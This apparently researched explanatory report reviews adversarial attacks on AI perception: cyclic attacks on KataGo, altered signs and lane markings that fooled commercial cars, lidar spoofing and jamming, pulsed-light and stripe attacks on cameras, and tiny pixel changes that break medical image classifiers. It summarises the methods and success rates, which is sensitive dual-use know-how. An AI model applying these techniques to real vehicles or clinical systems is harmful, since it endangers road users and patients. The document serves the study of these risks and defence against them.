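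It explains the gift attack even less, because the damage there is only two or three moves away. Wu looked at the network's raw outputs for these positions and found that its predictions didn't change with the version of the superko rule in force. The version almost never affects the result of a game, and similar shapes occur in ordinary play without causing harm. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those harmless cases. On that explanation, the gift attack exploits a separate blind spot about one rule. More search protects against it because a slightly deeper search reveals the loss. The defended programs were fairly inference-compute-robust against the gift attack, but not against the strongest cyclic adversaries.

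Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In their nine-round experiment, the attack steps took 18 times as much computing as the defence steps. They conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work if researchers could generate varied attacks with less computing. Wu's account gives reason to doubt this, because the collection would probably still miss some combinations. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program update itself while someone is attacking it, but they tested neither.

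### KataGo's current networks

According to the *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website, training to fix particular blind spots and misjudgements continued through 2025. Around the end of July 2026, the project released stronger networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, adopted the strongest of them within about a week and reported significantly better analysis with the same amount of search, including fewer errors in complicated fights.

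As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Their greater strength is weak evidence of resistance, because KataGo was already far stronger than the amateurs who can defend a ring. Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't show whether these networks are vulnerable, since it had far less training than KataGo and none of its hand-made cyclic positions. Replaying the old attacks would show little, because KataGo's 2023 networks also beat the original adversary. A useful test would involve training a new adversary against the new networks and measuring its win rate at several numbers of visits, including the tens of thousands at which the May 2024 network still lost.

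## Do altered road signs and lane markings mislead real cars?

Researchers have used altered signs, stickers on the road and images flashed on a billboard to make commercial cars misread speed limits, stop for no reason or steer into the wrong lane. Each test covered only a few car models. Many attacks that fool a sign detector in the laboratory have no effect on commercial cars, partly because driving systems rarely act on a single image.

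### From a camera image to the brakes

In a camera-based driving system, a neural network finds and labels the objects in each picture, which is called detection. A tracker links detections of the same object from one picture to the next. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and speed, and a controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the plan. Driver-assistance systems leave a person responsible for the driving, and some only show a recognised sign on the dashboard.

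Detectors miss things even when nobody is attacking them, so the tracker smooths over their mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe a common design in which the tracker starts following an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive camera frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, requires four detections to start and six misses to drop. If an attack hides a stop sign in 70% of frames, each independently, the chance that it hides the sign in any given six consecutive frames is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. One research design requires 40 consecutive misses, which would almost never happen at that rate.

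Timing matters as well. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph that is about 15 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 26 metres with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²). A car that hasn't noticed the stop sign by then can't stop before the line, and a car that has noticed it is already braking. To cause a missed stop, the attack therefore has to hide the sign while the car is still further away than this.

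### Demonstrations from 2018 to 2020

According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) in 2018, a method that can make a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The classifier was the researchers' own and did not control a car. A year later, Nir Morgulis and colleagues reported adversarial speed signs that fooled the sign-recognition system of a commercially available car.

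The first well-known tests of whether altered signs or markings could change a car's steering or speed were on Teslas. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, put stickers on the road, and Autopilot, which follows lane markings, steered the car into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so.

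McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. The security company's researchers began with stickers designed to fool their own classifier, and these also fooled the cars. They then removed stickers one at a time to see how few would work, and found that a single short strip of black tape could make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. One car's cruise control began accelerating towards 85, and the testers braked.

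This attack worked only on an early version of the cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way. It did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were starting to check signs against maps that list the correct limit. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix the older cars.

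In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They call such images phantoms because the car treats something without depth as a real object. At 30 frames a second, 125 milliseconds is about four frames, which is as many as the Apollo driving software needs to start tracking an object, so a tracker designed to ignore one-off errors can still accept a very brief image.

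All three Tesla experiments changed how a real car drove, and none needed a sophisticated pattern on the road. But they tested particular products of the time, and McAfee's result on the 2020 camera shows that such a weakness may disappear when the hardware or software changes.

### Published stop-sign attacks in simulation

Most academic studies in these years measured the share of video frames in which a detector missed or misread a sign. Wang and colleagues asked whether a high share would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from a driver's viewpoint at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they deleted detections at the measured miss rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers.

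The simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though the attacks often hid the stop sign from the detectors. The best attack hid it in 71.2% of frames on average, and the average over five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%.

The measurements for RP2, the attack with the 71.2% score, explain much of the gap. That score is an average over nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the attack got nearly the maximum score because the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. RP2 hid the sign only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car braking hard from 25 mph needs to stop, so the attack took effect too late to matter.

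The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to account for the whole car. Earlier attacks had trained equally on all sign sizes, but a sign looks small for most of a real approach and grows quickly only in the last few metres. The redesigned attacks matched this distribution of sizes and concentrated on the stretch of road before the braking point. The table gives the results for detectors from the widely used YOLO family. The second attack is known as FTE.

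| Attack and detector | Frames in which the original attack hid the sign | Runs over the stop line, original | Runs over the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Each figure for the redesigned attacks comes from ten runs. The table leaves out speeds at which the car failed to stop reliably even for an unaltered sign. The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the attack.

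The zero results for the original attacks also depend on the car's settings. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking rate, the original FTE attack caused violations in about 18% of runs at 35 mph, compared with 98% for the redesigned version. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs before the researchers improved it and 82% afterwards. So detection errors can affect a car's braking.

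The simulation may understate how effective the attacks are because it deleted detections at random. Real misses probably come in clusters, for instance when light falls on a sign at a certain angle, which would make a long run of misses more likely. However, the attackers had white-box access to freely available detectors, and a person attacking a commercial car would not have that access.

### What happened on commercial cars

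Ningfei Wang, who led the simulation study, then led the first large test of published sign attacks on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tried three of these attacks on the sign recognition of several cars. Only 2 of the 30 combinations tested worked, but an attack that worked could succeed 100% of the time against that function of that car.

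One likely reason for the low total is that an attack built to fool one detector often fails on others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used digital images to test an older fake-sign attack called SIB. The detector SIB was built on mistook the pattern for a stop sign 98.6% of the time, while seven other detectors did so between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time.

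The commercial test also found that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory over a stretch of road, even if the camera no longer detects it. The researchers called this spatial memorisation. The memory can remain after the car has passed the sign, so researchers have to drive away and make sure it has cleared before repeating a test.

Memory has opposite effects on the two main kinds of sign attack. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to keep it hidden all the way, because one successful recognition may be enough for the car to remember it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only briefly. If *p* is the chance that the camera recognises the sign in any one frame, frames are independent, and a single recognition fills the memory, then over *n* frames

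$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=(1-p)^n \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers})=1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a car's camera has an independent 10% chance of recognising a sign in each of 20 frames as the car approaches, and the car stores the sign after one recognition. An attack that hides a real sign this well scores 90% when judged frame by frame, but has only a 12% chance of keeping the sign out of the car's memory. A fake sign recognised at the same rate scores 10%, but has an 88% chance of being stored. A car that needs several recognitions in a row would store both kinds of sign less often, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

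The paper therefore scores attacks by their effect on the whole recognition system, with one metric for attacks that hide a sign (SysHA) and another for attacks that make a fake one appear (SysAA). Most earlier work scored attacks frame by frame, which tends to exaggerate the threat from hidden signs and understate the threat from fake ones. Rescoring the published attacks with the new metrics contradicted some of the earlier claims about them. By these metrics, disappearing stop signs, the best-known example in this field, are also a less likely danger than fake signs on cars with such a memory.

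### Fake signs that production cars accepted

Ma and colleagues developed DiffSign, an attack of the kind that memory helps. It uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector mistakes for a particular road sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past printed examples, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of runs. The rate in the earlier commercial test was 6.67%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier test covered older attacks and more combinations, while this one covered a new attack, two cars and two types of sign, on one sunny afternoon.

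In tests with the researchers' own detectors, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that the success rate against a full recognition system with memory could reach 100% even at night. Of 121 people shown the images, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life.

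An experimenter judged success on the real cars by watching the dashboard, so the test shows that the cars accepted the sign but not whether they braked for it. The researchers tested braking only in simulation, where a car stopped needlessly for the DiffSign stop sign in all ten runs but did not stop for any of three older fakes. The older pattern they examined in detail began to work only at about 15 metres, too close to affect the car's decision, whereas DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres.

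Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, both members of the simulation team, also worked on DiffSign. This gives the studies a consistent method, but no separate group has yet confirmed their results on production cars.

### Lane markings

Lane-keeping lets an attacker influence the steering more directly, because the car follows the lines its camera sees and a false line changes where it tries to go. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys attacks that use patches on the road, shadows, tyre marks, and lanes projected by drones or shown on digital billboards. It also adds an attack that uses inconspicuous interference at the roadside against systems that map the road as they drive.

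*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested shadows that look like painted lines. The researchers built a full-size version for less than $250 in a controlled area similar to a street, then drove a car towards it from a point where the system had recognised the real markings. The attack requires a structure beside the road and works only at certain hours because it depends on the sun.

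Tesla's answer to Tencent, that the driver can take over, holds only if the driver has enough time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Takami Sato and colleagues on patches that look like part of the road surface and can push a car with automated lane centring out of its lane before the driver can react. Attacks that cause a needless stop or a wrong speed give the driver longer to react, unless another car is close behind.

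### Tests that let the car respond

In a closed-loop test, each of the car's actions changes what its camera sees next, as on a road, and the test counts outcomes such as missed stops instead of misread frames. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran such tests, nearly always in simulators. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car stopped correctly at an ordinary stop sign but braked late and passed altered ones. This seems to contradict the zeros in the 2023 simulation. However, the detector was already weak, finding the unaltered sign only 75% of the time, and the car reached the sign just after getting up to full speed, which left little room for delay.

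*AdROD* (2026) tested a defence in closed loop and distinguished a safe stop, a stop on or slightly over the line, and a missed stop. One version of the defence waits until a tracked sign has been missing for several frames before it concludes that the car is under attack. At higher speeds, the sign appears in fewer frames and the car travels farther during each frame of waiting, so the response comes later. The tracker helps the car ignore brief detection errors, but it can also delay the car's reaction to errors caused deliberately.

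Poor visibility can make an attack more effective. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined altered stop signs with severe sun glare or fog. In the glare, the system could not reliably read the sign within the distance needed for safety, and small changes in the sun's height made a large difference. Tests on a clear day may therefore understate the danger, though an attacker would have to wait for the right conditions.

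*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests a more ambitious attack, meant to take a car somewhere its passengers did not choose. The attacker drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns on the back of their own vehicle, changing them as the victim responds, while both vehicles obey traffic rules. In simulation, 34 of 39 attempts brought the victim to the attacker's destination. The physical test used DonkeyCar, a small model car, so it is weak evidence about production cars with other sensors. The attack also requires someone to drive in front of the victim for the whole journey.

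### How worried should anyone be?

The danger may be small because trackers ignore brief detection errors, maps supply speed limits, a human driver can intervene, and other sensors may catch what the camera misses. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) also found that drivers and basic safety mechanisms are important in preventing harm when cruise control is attacked. Mobileye told The Drive that signs carrying written commands for cars that use vision-language models would be a concern only for a system that relied on one such model alone. McAfee described its own work on speed signs as "highly academic at this time".

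Concerned researchers can answer that several of these protections work only under certain conditions. The 2023 simulation suggests that the tracker stops attacks designed without it in mind, but that attacks designed to account for it can get past it. Remembering signs protects against attacks that hide real ones, but makes fake ones more effective. Maps can't simply overrule cameras, because they often omit temporary signs at roadworks. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, although it may have more sensors than the cars in these tests. Attacks on those sensors are a separate problem.

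The likelihood of an attack depends on motive and risk as well as technique. Nassi and colleagues suggested in an early version of their paper that earlier attacks on driver-assistance systems had stayed in the laboratory because the attacker risked being identified. Altering a billboard from a distance reduces that risk. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has simpler means, such as removing a stop sign, which misleads people too. An adversarial sign, however, can affect cars of one model while other drivers notice nothing.

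No test has yet counted missed stops, needless braking or lane departures in current production cars over many runs and in varied conditions. The old Tesla demonstrations measured such effects on a few cars, while the newer commercial tests cover more recent cars but measure only whether the sign registers. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, found in April 2026 that a comprehensive evaluation in moving, real-world settings was still lacking. Until someone does that test, the evidence supports concern about fake signs on particular models more than concern about attacks that hide a stop sign from the car.

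## Can an attacker deceive a car's lidar, cameras and depth sensing directly?

An attacker can interfere with a car's sensors so that the car receives a false distance or a spoiled image of an ordinary road, whereas an altered road sign misleads the car through an accurate image. Researchers have interfered with lidar, cameras that merge several exposures, and paired cameras that judge depth. Most tested a sensor on its own or in a parked or slow vehicle, but two teams showed that the error caused emergency braking in a full driving system.

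### False echoes in lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and times each echo. If an echo returns after time *t*, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and the 2 allows for the trip out and back. An echo from 10 metres away takes about 67 billionths of a second. Each sweep yields a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of thousands of measured points, and a neural network looks for cars and pedestrians in it.

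The formula holds only if the light came from the lidar's own pulse. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can send a pulse into the receiver and make the lidar record a point where there is nothing. The later the pulse arrives, the farther away the false point appears. An error of ten billionths of a second shifts it by 1.5 metres, so the attacker has to match the lidar's timing closely. This requires knowing the lidar's scan pattern, and these patterns are public, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks that shares its name with MITRE's database.

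By 2017, researchers had faked echoes on a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar tested on its own, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). Making false points register as a car was harder, because the object-detection network detected nothing in most arrangements of points. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues used optimisation to find arrangements that it would detect as objects. Their method, Adv-LiDAR, made the Apollo driving software detect a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). The 2020 survey reports a 75% success rate for the method.

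Adv-LiDAR needed white-box access. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that did not, and reliably placed up to 200 false points on the VLP-16. A nearby car reflects far more points than that, but distant or half-hidden cars reflect few, so a detector has to accept small clusters as cars. The evidence that these false cars would affect driving came from Apollo's simulator.

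Later equipment can inject thousands of false points. *Navigating Threats*, a 2024 survey, describes PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack that researchers tested with the attacker's and victim's cars moving at similar speeds. This is easier than hitting a passing car from the roadside, because the victim's sensor barely moves relative to the laser.

### Hiding real objects from lidar

An attacker can make a car brake unnecessarily by faking an obstacle, or keep driving toward a pedestrian by hiding them from its sensors. Lidars discard echoes from closer than a minimum distance, and attackers can use this to hide an object. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), the attackers sent false echoes that seemed to come from inside this distance. The lidar kept these instead of the real echoes, then discarded them as too close, which left no points in that direction.

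Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes how researchers used a laser at the side of the road, about 15 feet (4.5 metres) away, to delete lidar data for stationary obstacles and moving pedestrians. They used basic camera tracking equipment to keep the laser on a slow-moving vehicle.

Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses and give each pulse a recognisable signature to reject light from other sources. This makes it harder for an attacker to place false points precisely. Attackers can instead fire pulses much more often than the lidar does, without matching its timing. Nearly every measurement then picks up several false echoes, and the point cloud becomes almost random noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites research that found no existing countermeasure sufficient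 to prevent failures such as missed pedestrians.

Such noise is easy to notice, though. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that jamming usually causes an abrupt change in the density of points and that its effects end when the interference stops. A car that detects jamming can slow down or stop, even if it can't recover the missing data.

False echoes can also mislead a car about its own position. Some vehicles locate themselves by matching each lidar scan against earlier ones, and false points that shift over time can make the match inaccurate. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in places with many distinctive features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed one that succeeded much more often in urban and indoor settings. They could also detect it by comparing the lidar's estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

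An attacker can deceive lidar with a mirror instead of a laser. The mirror redirects the lidar's pulses, which can hide whatever is behind it or make a reflected object appear in empty space. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a symposium on vehicle security, describes a test by Selma Yahia and colleagues on a complete vehicle running the driving software Autoware. Mirrors as small as 0.18 square metres, costing under $60, could produce false objects that the software labelled as vehicles with 74% confidence. The researchers traced such errors through planning and control to emergency braking.

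### Pulsed light and merged exposures

It is hard to capture both glare and deep shadow in one picture, so many cameras take several in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), works only if the lighting stays about the same while the camera takes them.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that condition with a pulsed flashlight. A pulse may add a lot of light to a long exposure and little or none to a short one, so the exposures no longer match and the merged image may come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The researchers had no access to the cameras' internal data, didn't know how the camera software merged exposures, and didn't synchronise the light exactly with the shutter.

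They tested seven cameras indoors from 2 metres away in dim light. They compared the attack with a steady light of matched brightness and with a light that flashed at random rates, to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under attack than in each comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
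|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, not using HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These figures overstate the attack's strength because both comparison scenes had a bright light in them. The Wyze security camera's picture was only a little darker under attack (median brightness 9.0) than in the same dark room with no flashlight (11.2). The camera did treat the scene as too dark to see, though, and switched on its spotlight or infrared lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the others.

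The camera that wasn't using HDR also gave frames at least 50% darker than the comparisons 27% to 30% of the time, so merging exposures doesn't explain the whole effect. The attack weakens with distance and in daylight. On the iPhone, the typical change in brightness at 8 metres was about a fifth of that at 2 metres. In simulated daylight, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest range.

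The eighth camera was part of a comma 3X, a device that runs software called OpenPilot to add driver assistance to ordinary cars. The car was parked, with the flashlight 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them.

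OpenPilot's screen normally showed a blocked path in red when an object was in the way. Under attack, it showed neither a blocked path nor a clear one. The researchers could not see what was happening inside the software, and they do not claim that detection, planning or control failed.

### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones do. If *B* is the distance between the lenses, *f* their focal length measured in pixels and *s* the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

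$$Z=\frac{f\,B}{s}$$

The software finds *s* by searching the right-hand image for the best match to a given part of the left-hand image. A repeated pattern has several matches that look equally good.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between lenses as common in autonomous driving. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the back of a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels also fit, which would put the car at 15 or 7.5 metres.

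Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control how far away real obstacles appeared to be. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of these cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

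The team also tried the attack on a real vehicle, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the perception system placed part of the car closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation.

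Repeating a pattern isn't always enough to deceive depth sensing. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated patch 7 metres away produced a depth estimate of 7.1 metres, and the researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure to cause a larger error. Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for lens alignment, which may explain why simple patterns were enough for them.

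### Film over a sensor

Driving software uses a sensor's mounting angle to calculate where objects are relative to the car. In work that won the best paper award at VehicleSec 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues attacked lidars and cameras by covering them with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. If the film shifts the view by 20 degrees, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lanes away.

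The USENIX summary reports laboratory experiments and tests on a real autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift significantly disrupted the camera's lane detection and the lidar's estimates of the car's own movement, errors that could send a car into the opposite lane. The shift hardly changed object detectors' confidence, because a car still looks like a car through the film. A check that looks only for falling confidence would therefore miss the attack.

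Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car, although the sensors are within reach from outside and few owners inspect them. Visible damage can have a related effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies how scratches on a lens or its cover distort estimates of distance.

### Cameras and lidar together

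Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one account of the surroundings, should make these attacks harder because a false car made of lidar points doesn't appear in the camera image. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues confirmed in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that simple lidar spoofing failed against fusion for this reason.

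The team then found a way around it. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, because everything along one line of sight falls on the same spot in the image. A car's outline in the image therefore narrows its position only to a widening wedge of space, called a frustum, that extends away from the camera. False lidar points placed in a real car's frustum match the image but make the car appear at the wrong distance. All eight perception algorithms the team tested were significantly vulnerable, including those that combined camera and lidar.

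An attacker can also try to deceive the camera and lidar with one object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object to go undetected by both sensors at once. The attacker only has to leave it in the road, with no aiming or timing. *SoK*, the April 2026 review of attacks on car perception, simulated a combined attack with infrared light on the camera and false echoes on the lidar, and warned that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to keep cars safe.

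How much fusion helps depends on what the attack changes and which sensor the software relies on most. A separate review from September 2025, also titled *SoK*, describes how hiding an object by lidar spoofing could lead to a collision. The attacker has to keep up the interference until the car is close to the hidden object, and the fusion software has to rely mainly on lidar. When the camera is under attack, Domeke and colleagues point out, lidar and radar may still detect an obstacle but can't replace the camera for reading the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign.

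### Would anyone do this?

Equipment is rarely the main obstacle, since a flashlight, a mirror or a sheet of film costs little. Lidar spoofing takes more skill because the attacker must aim precisely, time the signal closely and keep the beam on the sensor, which is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. If a car passes 5 metres away at 50 km/h, the attacker must turn their aim at about 160 degrees a second when it is closest. Standing far down the road reduces the turning but makes the sensor a smaller target. Automatic tracking can help, as the roadside demonstration showed with a slow vehicle, and better equipment could presumably follow faster ones.

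The attacker also has to be near the car. The flashlight was 2 or 3 metres away in the main camera tests, and someone has to stick the film on by hand. A person that close could endanger any car, whatever its sensors, by throwing something at the windscreen or putting an obstacle in the road. They could also stop a driverless taxi by standing in front of it.

In a keynote at VehicleSec 2026, the computer scientist Stefan Savage said that researchers have taken remote control of ordinary cars, including their brakes and steering, yet there is little evidence of similar attacks by criminals. André Weimerskirch, an automotive security executive, said that confirmed incidents are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning, which means modifying a car's engine software. Both were talking about car hacking in general, but sensor attacks are even less useful to a thief.

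Sensor attacks can be harder to trace than cruder methods. A projected pattern or a burst of laser light leaves nothing on the road, and investigators might blame the car for the crash. That could appeal to someone who wants to harm a particular passenger or discredit a manufacturer, but it is a narrower danger than a cheap attack that anyone could carry out on any car.

Some of these failures can happen without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, told the University of Florida that "these things can also happen naturally", since fences and other regularly spaced objects can confuse stereo matching too. Mirrors and scratched lenses are also common on the road, so manufacturers have reason to correct these errors even if attacks remain rare.

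## How can medical and scientific image analysis be made to fail?

Researchers have made medical image classifiers mislabel almost every image by changing each pixel by about one brightness step out of 255. Most of these experiments relied on white-box access to research models, which an attacker outside the laboratory would seldom have. In astronomy and other research imaging, ordinary noise can cause serious errors even without an attacker.

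### Who would alter an image, and where?

The best-known argument that someone might attack medical software comes from a 2019 article in *Science* by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues. According to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-care software, they argued that the American health system gives people both a reason and an opportunity to do so. Government agencies often require insurers to cover a procedure when a patient meets set criteria, so a clinic that earns money from the procedure could gain by altering a scan so that the software finds the patient eligible. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of health-care research, adds that insurers are likely to use such software to decide claims worth billions of dollars.

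A dishonest clinic would usually want the software to find a disease that isn't there. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* tested such an attack, in which faint changes to scans of people without COVID-19 made a classifier report the disease.

Ma and colleagues, in their 2019 study of medical images, mention sabotage, in which someone alters a scan to cause a wrong diagnosis. They also note that image analysis is increasingly used in drug approvals, where a company could profit from a favourable reading. A dishonest researcher might alter data to make a model look better than it is, which is hard to notice because the result looks like a success. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, cite work by Rosenblatt and others in which tiny changes to biomedical data greatly inflated a model's measured performance.

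Finlayson and colleagues also gave technical reasons for concern. Hospitals take medical images in a highly standardised way, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for changes in light and position, as they would with a printed road sign. Many published systems use the same basic network design, so an attack on one is more likely to work on another. Experts disagree about borderline images, so they may be unable to tell whether someone has tampered with one.

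Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, describe ways someone could alter an image of a tissue slide. A person with access to the hospital's image archive, or to the website that receives slide images for a second opinion, could change the image file. Someone in the supply chain could etch a faint pattern into the glass slide, and the scanner would record it along with the tissue. Wang and colleagues tested only digital changes.

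Fraud is easiest for the clinic that produces the image, because it doesn't need to break into any system. An intruder in a hospital network could replace an entire scan, and text hidden in a scan can mislead AI systems that also follow written instructions.

None of these studies describes a real malicious attack on a medical or scientific image classifier, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) calls the threat "theoretical". But the studies were laboratory experiments that did not search for incidents, and a successful attack could pass for an ordinary misreading, so it remains uncertain whether anyone has tried one. The experiments also attacked research models, not approved products such as Transpara and MammoScreen, which *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep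 Learning Models* lists among the software American regulators have cleared for reading mammograms.

### Changes of one brightness step

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They then attacked the networks with full access to the weights. The table shows the networks' accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1 step in 255.

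| Images | No attack | FGSM (one step) | PGD (repeated steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

The X-ray network was weak even before the attack, with an AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing. Its 94% accuracy probably reflects a test set in which most X-rays showed no disease. The retina and skin networks were better, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79, but they failed just as badly under PGD.

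PGD reduced the X-ray network's accuracy to 0.6% even when changes were limited to 0.3 of a brightness step. Saving the image in a format with 256 brightness levels would round away changes that small, so the attacker would have to use a finer format or feed the image straight into the network.

Medical classifiers seem easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs, but the gap is probably smaller than eightfold. Ma and colleagues report that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8 steps to succeed reliably, but that figure is for attacks that aim at one particular wrong label. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network got only 3.7% of images right when an attack could change them by 3 steps.

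Ma and colleagues suggest that biological texture explains part of the weakness. They mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer, and in some medical images these pixels covered a large area, including parts irrelevant to the disease. They give more weight to the size of the network, which they consider too complex for the medical tasks. Engineers built ResNet-50 for large collections of varied photographs, while the medical tasks need much simpler patterns. Small changes to a medical image raised the network's error extremely steeply, but small changes to an everyday photograph barely raised it. Excess complexity is a plausible explanation for the steep rise, but Ma and colleagues varied the images and not the size of the network, so their comparison can't isolate the cause.

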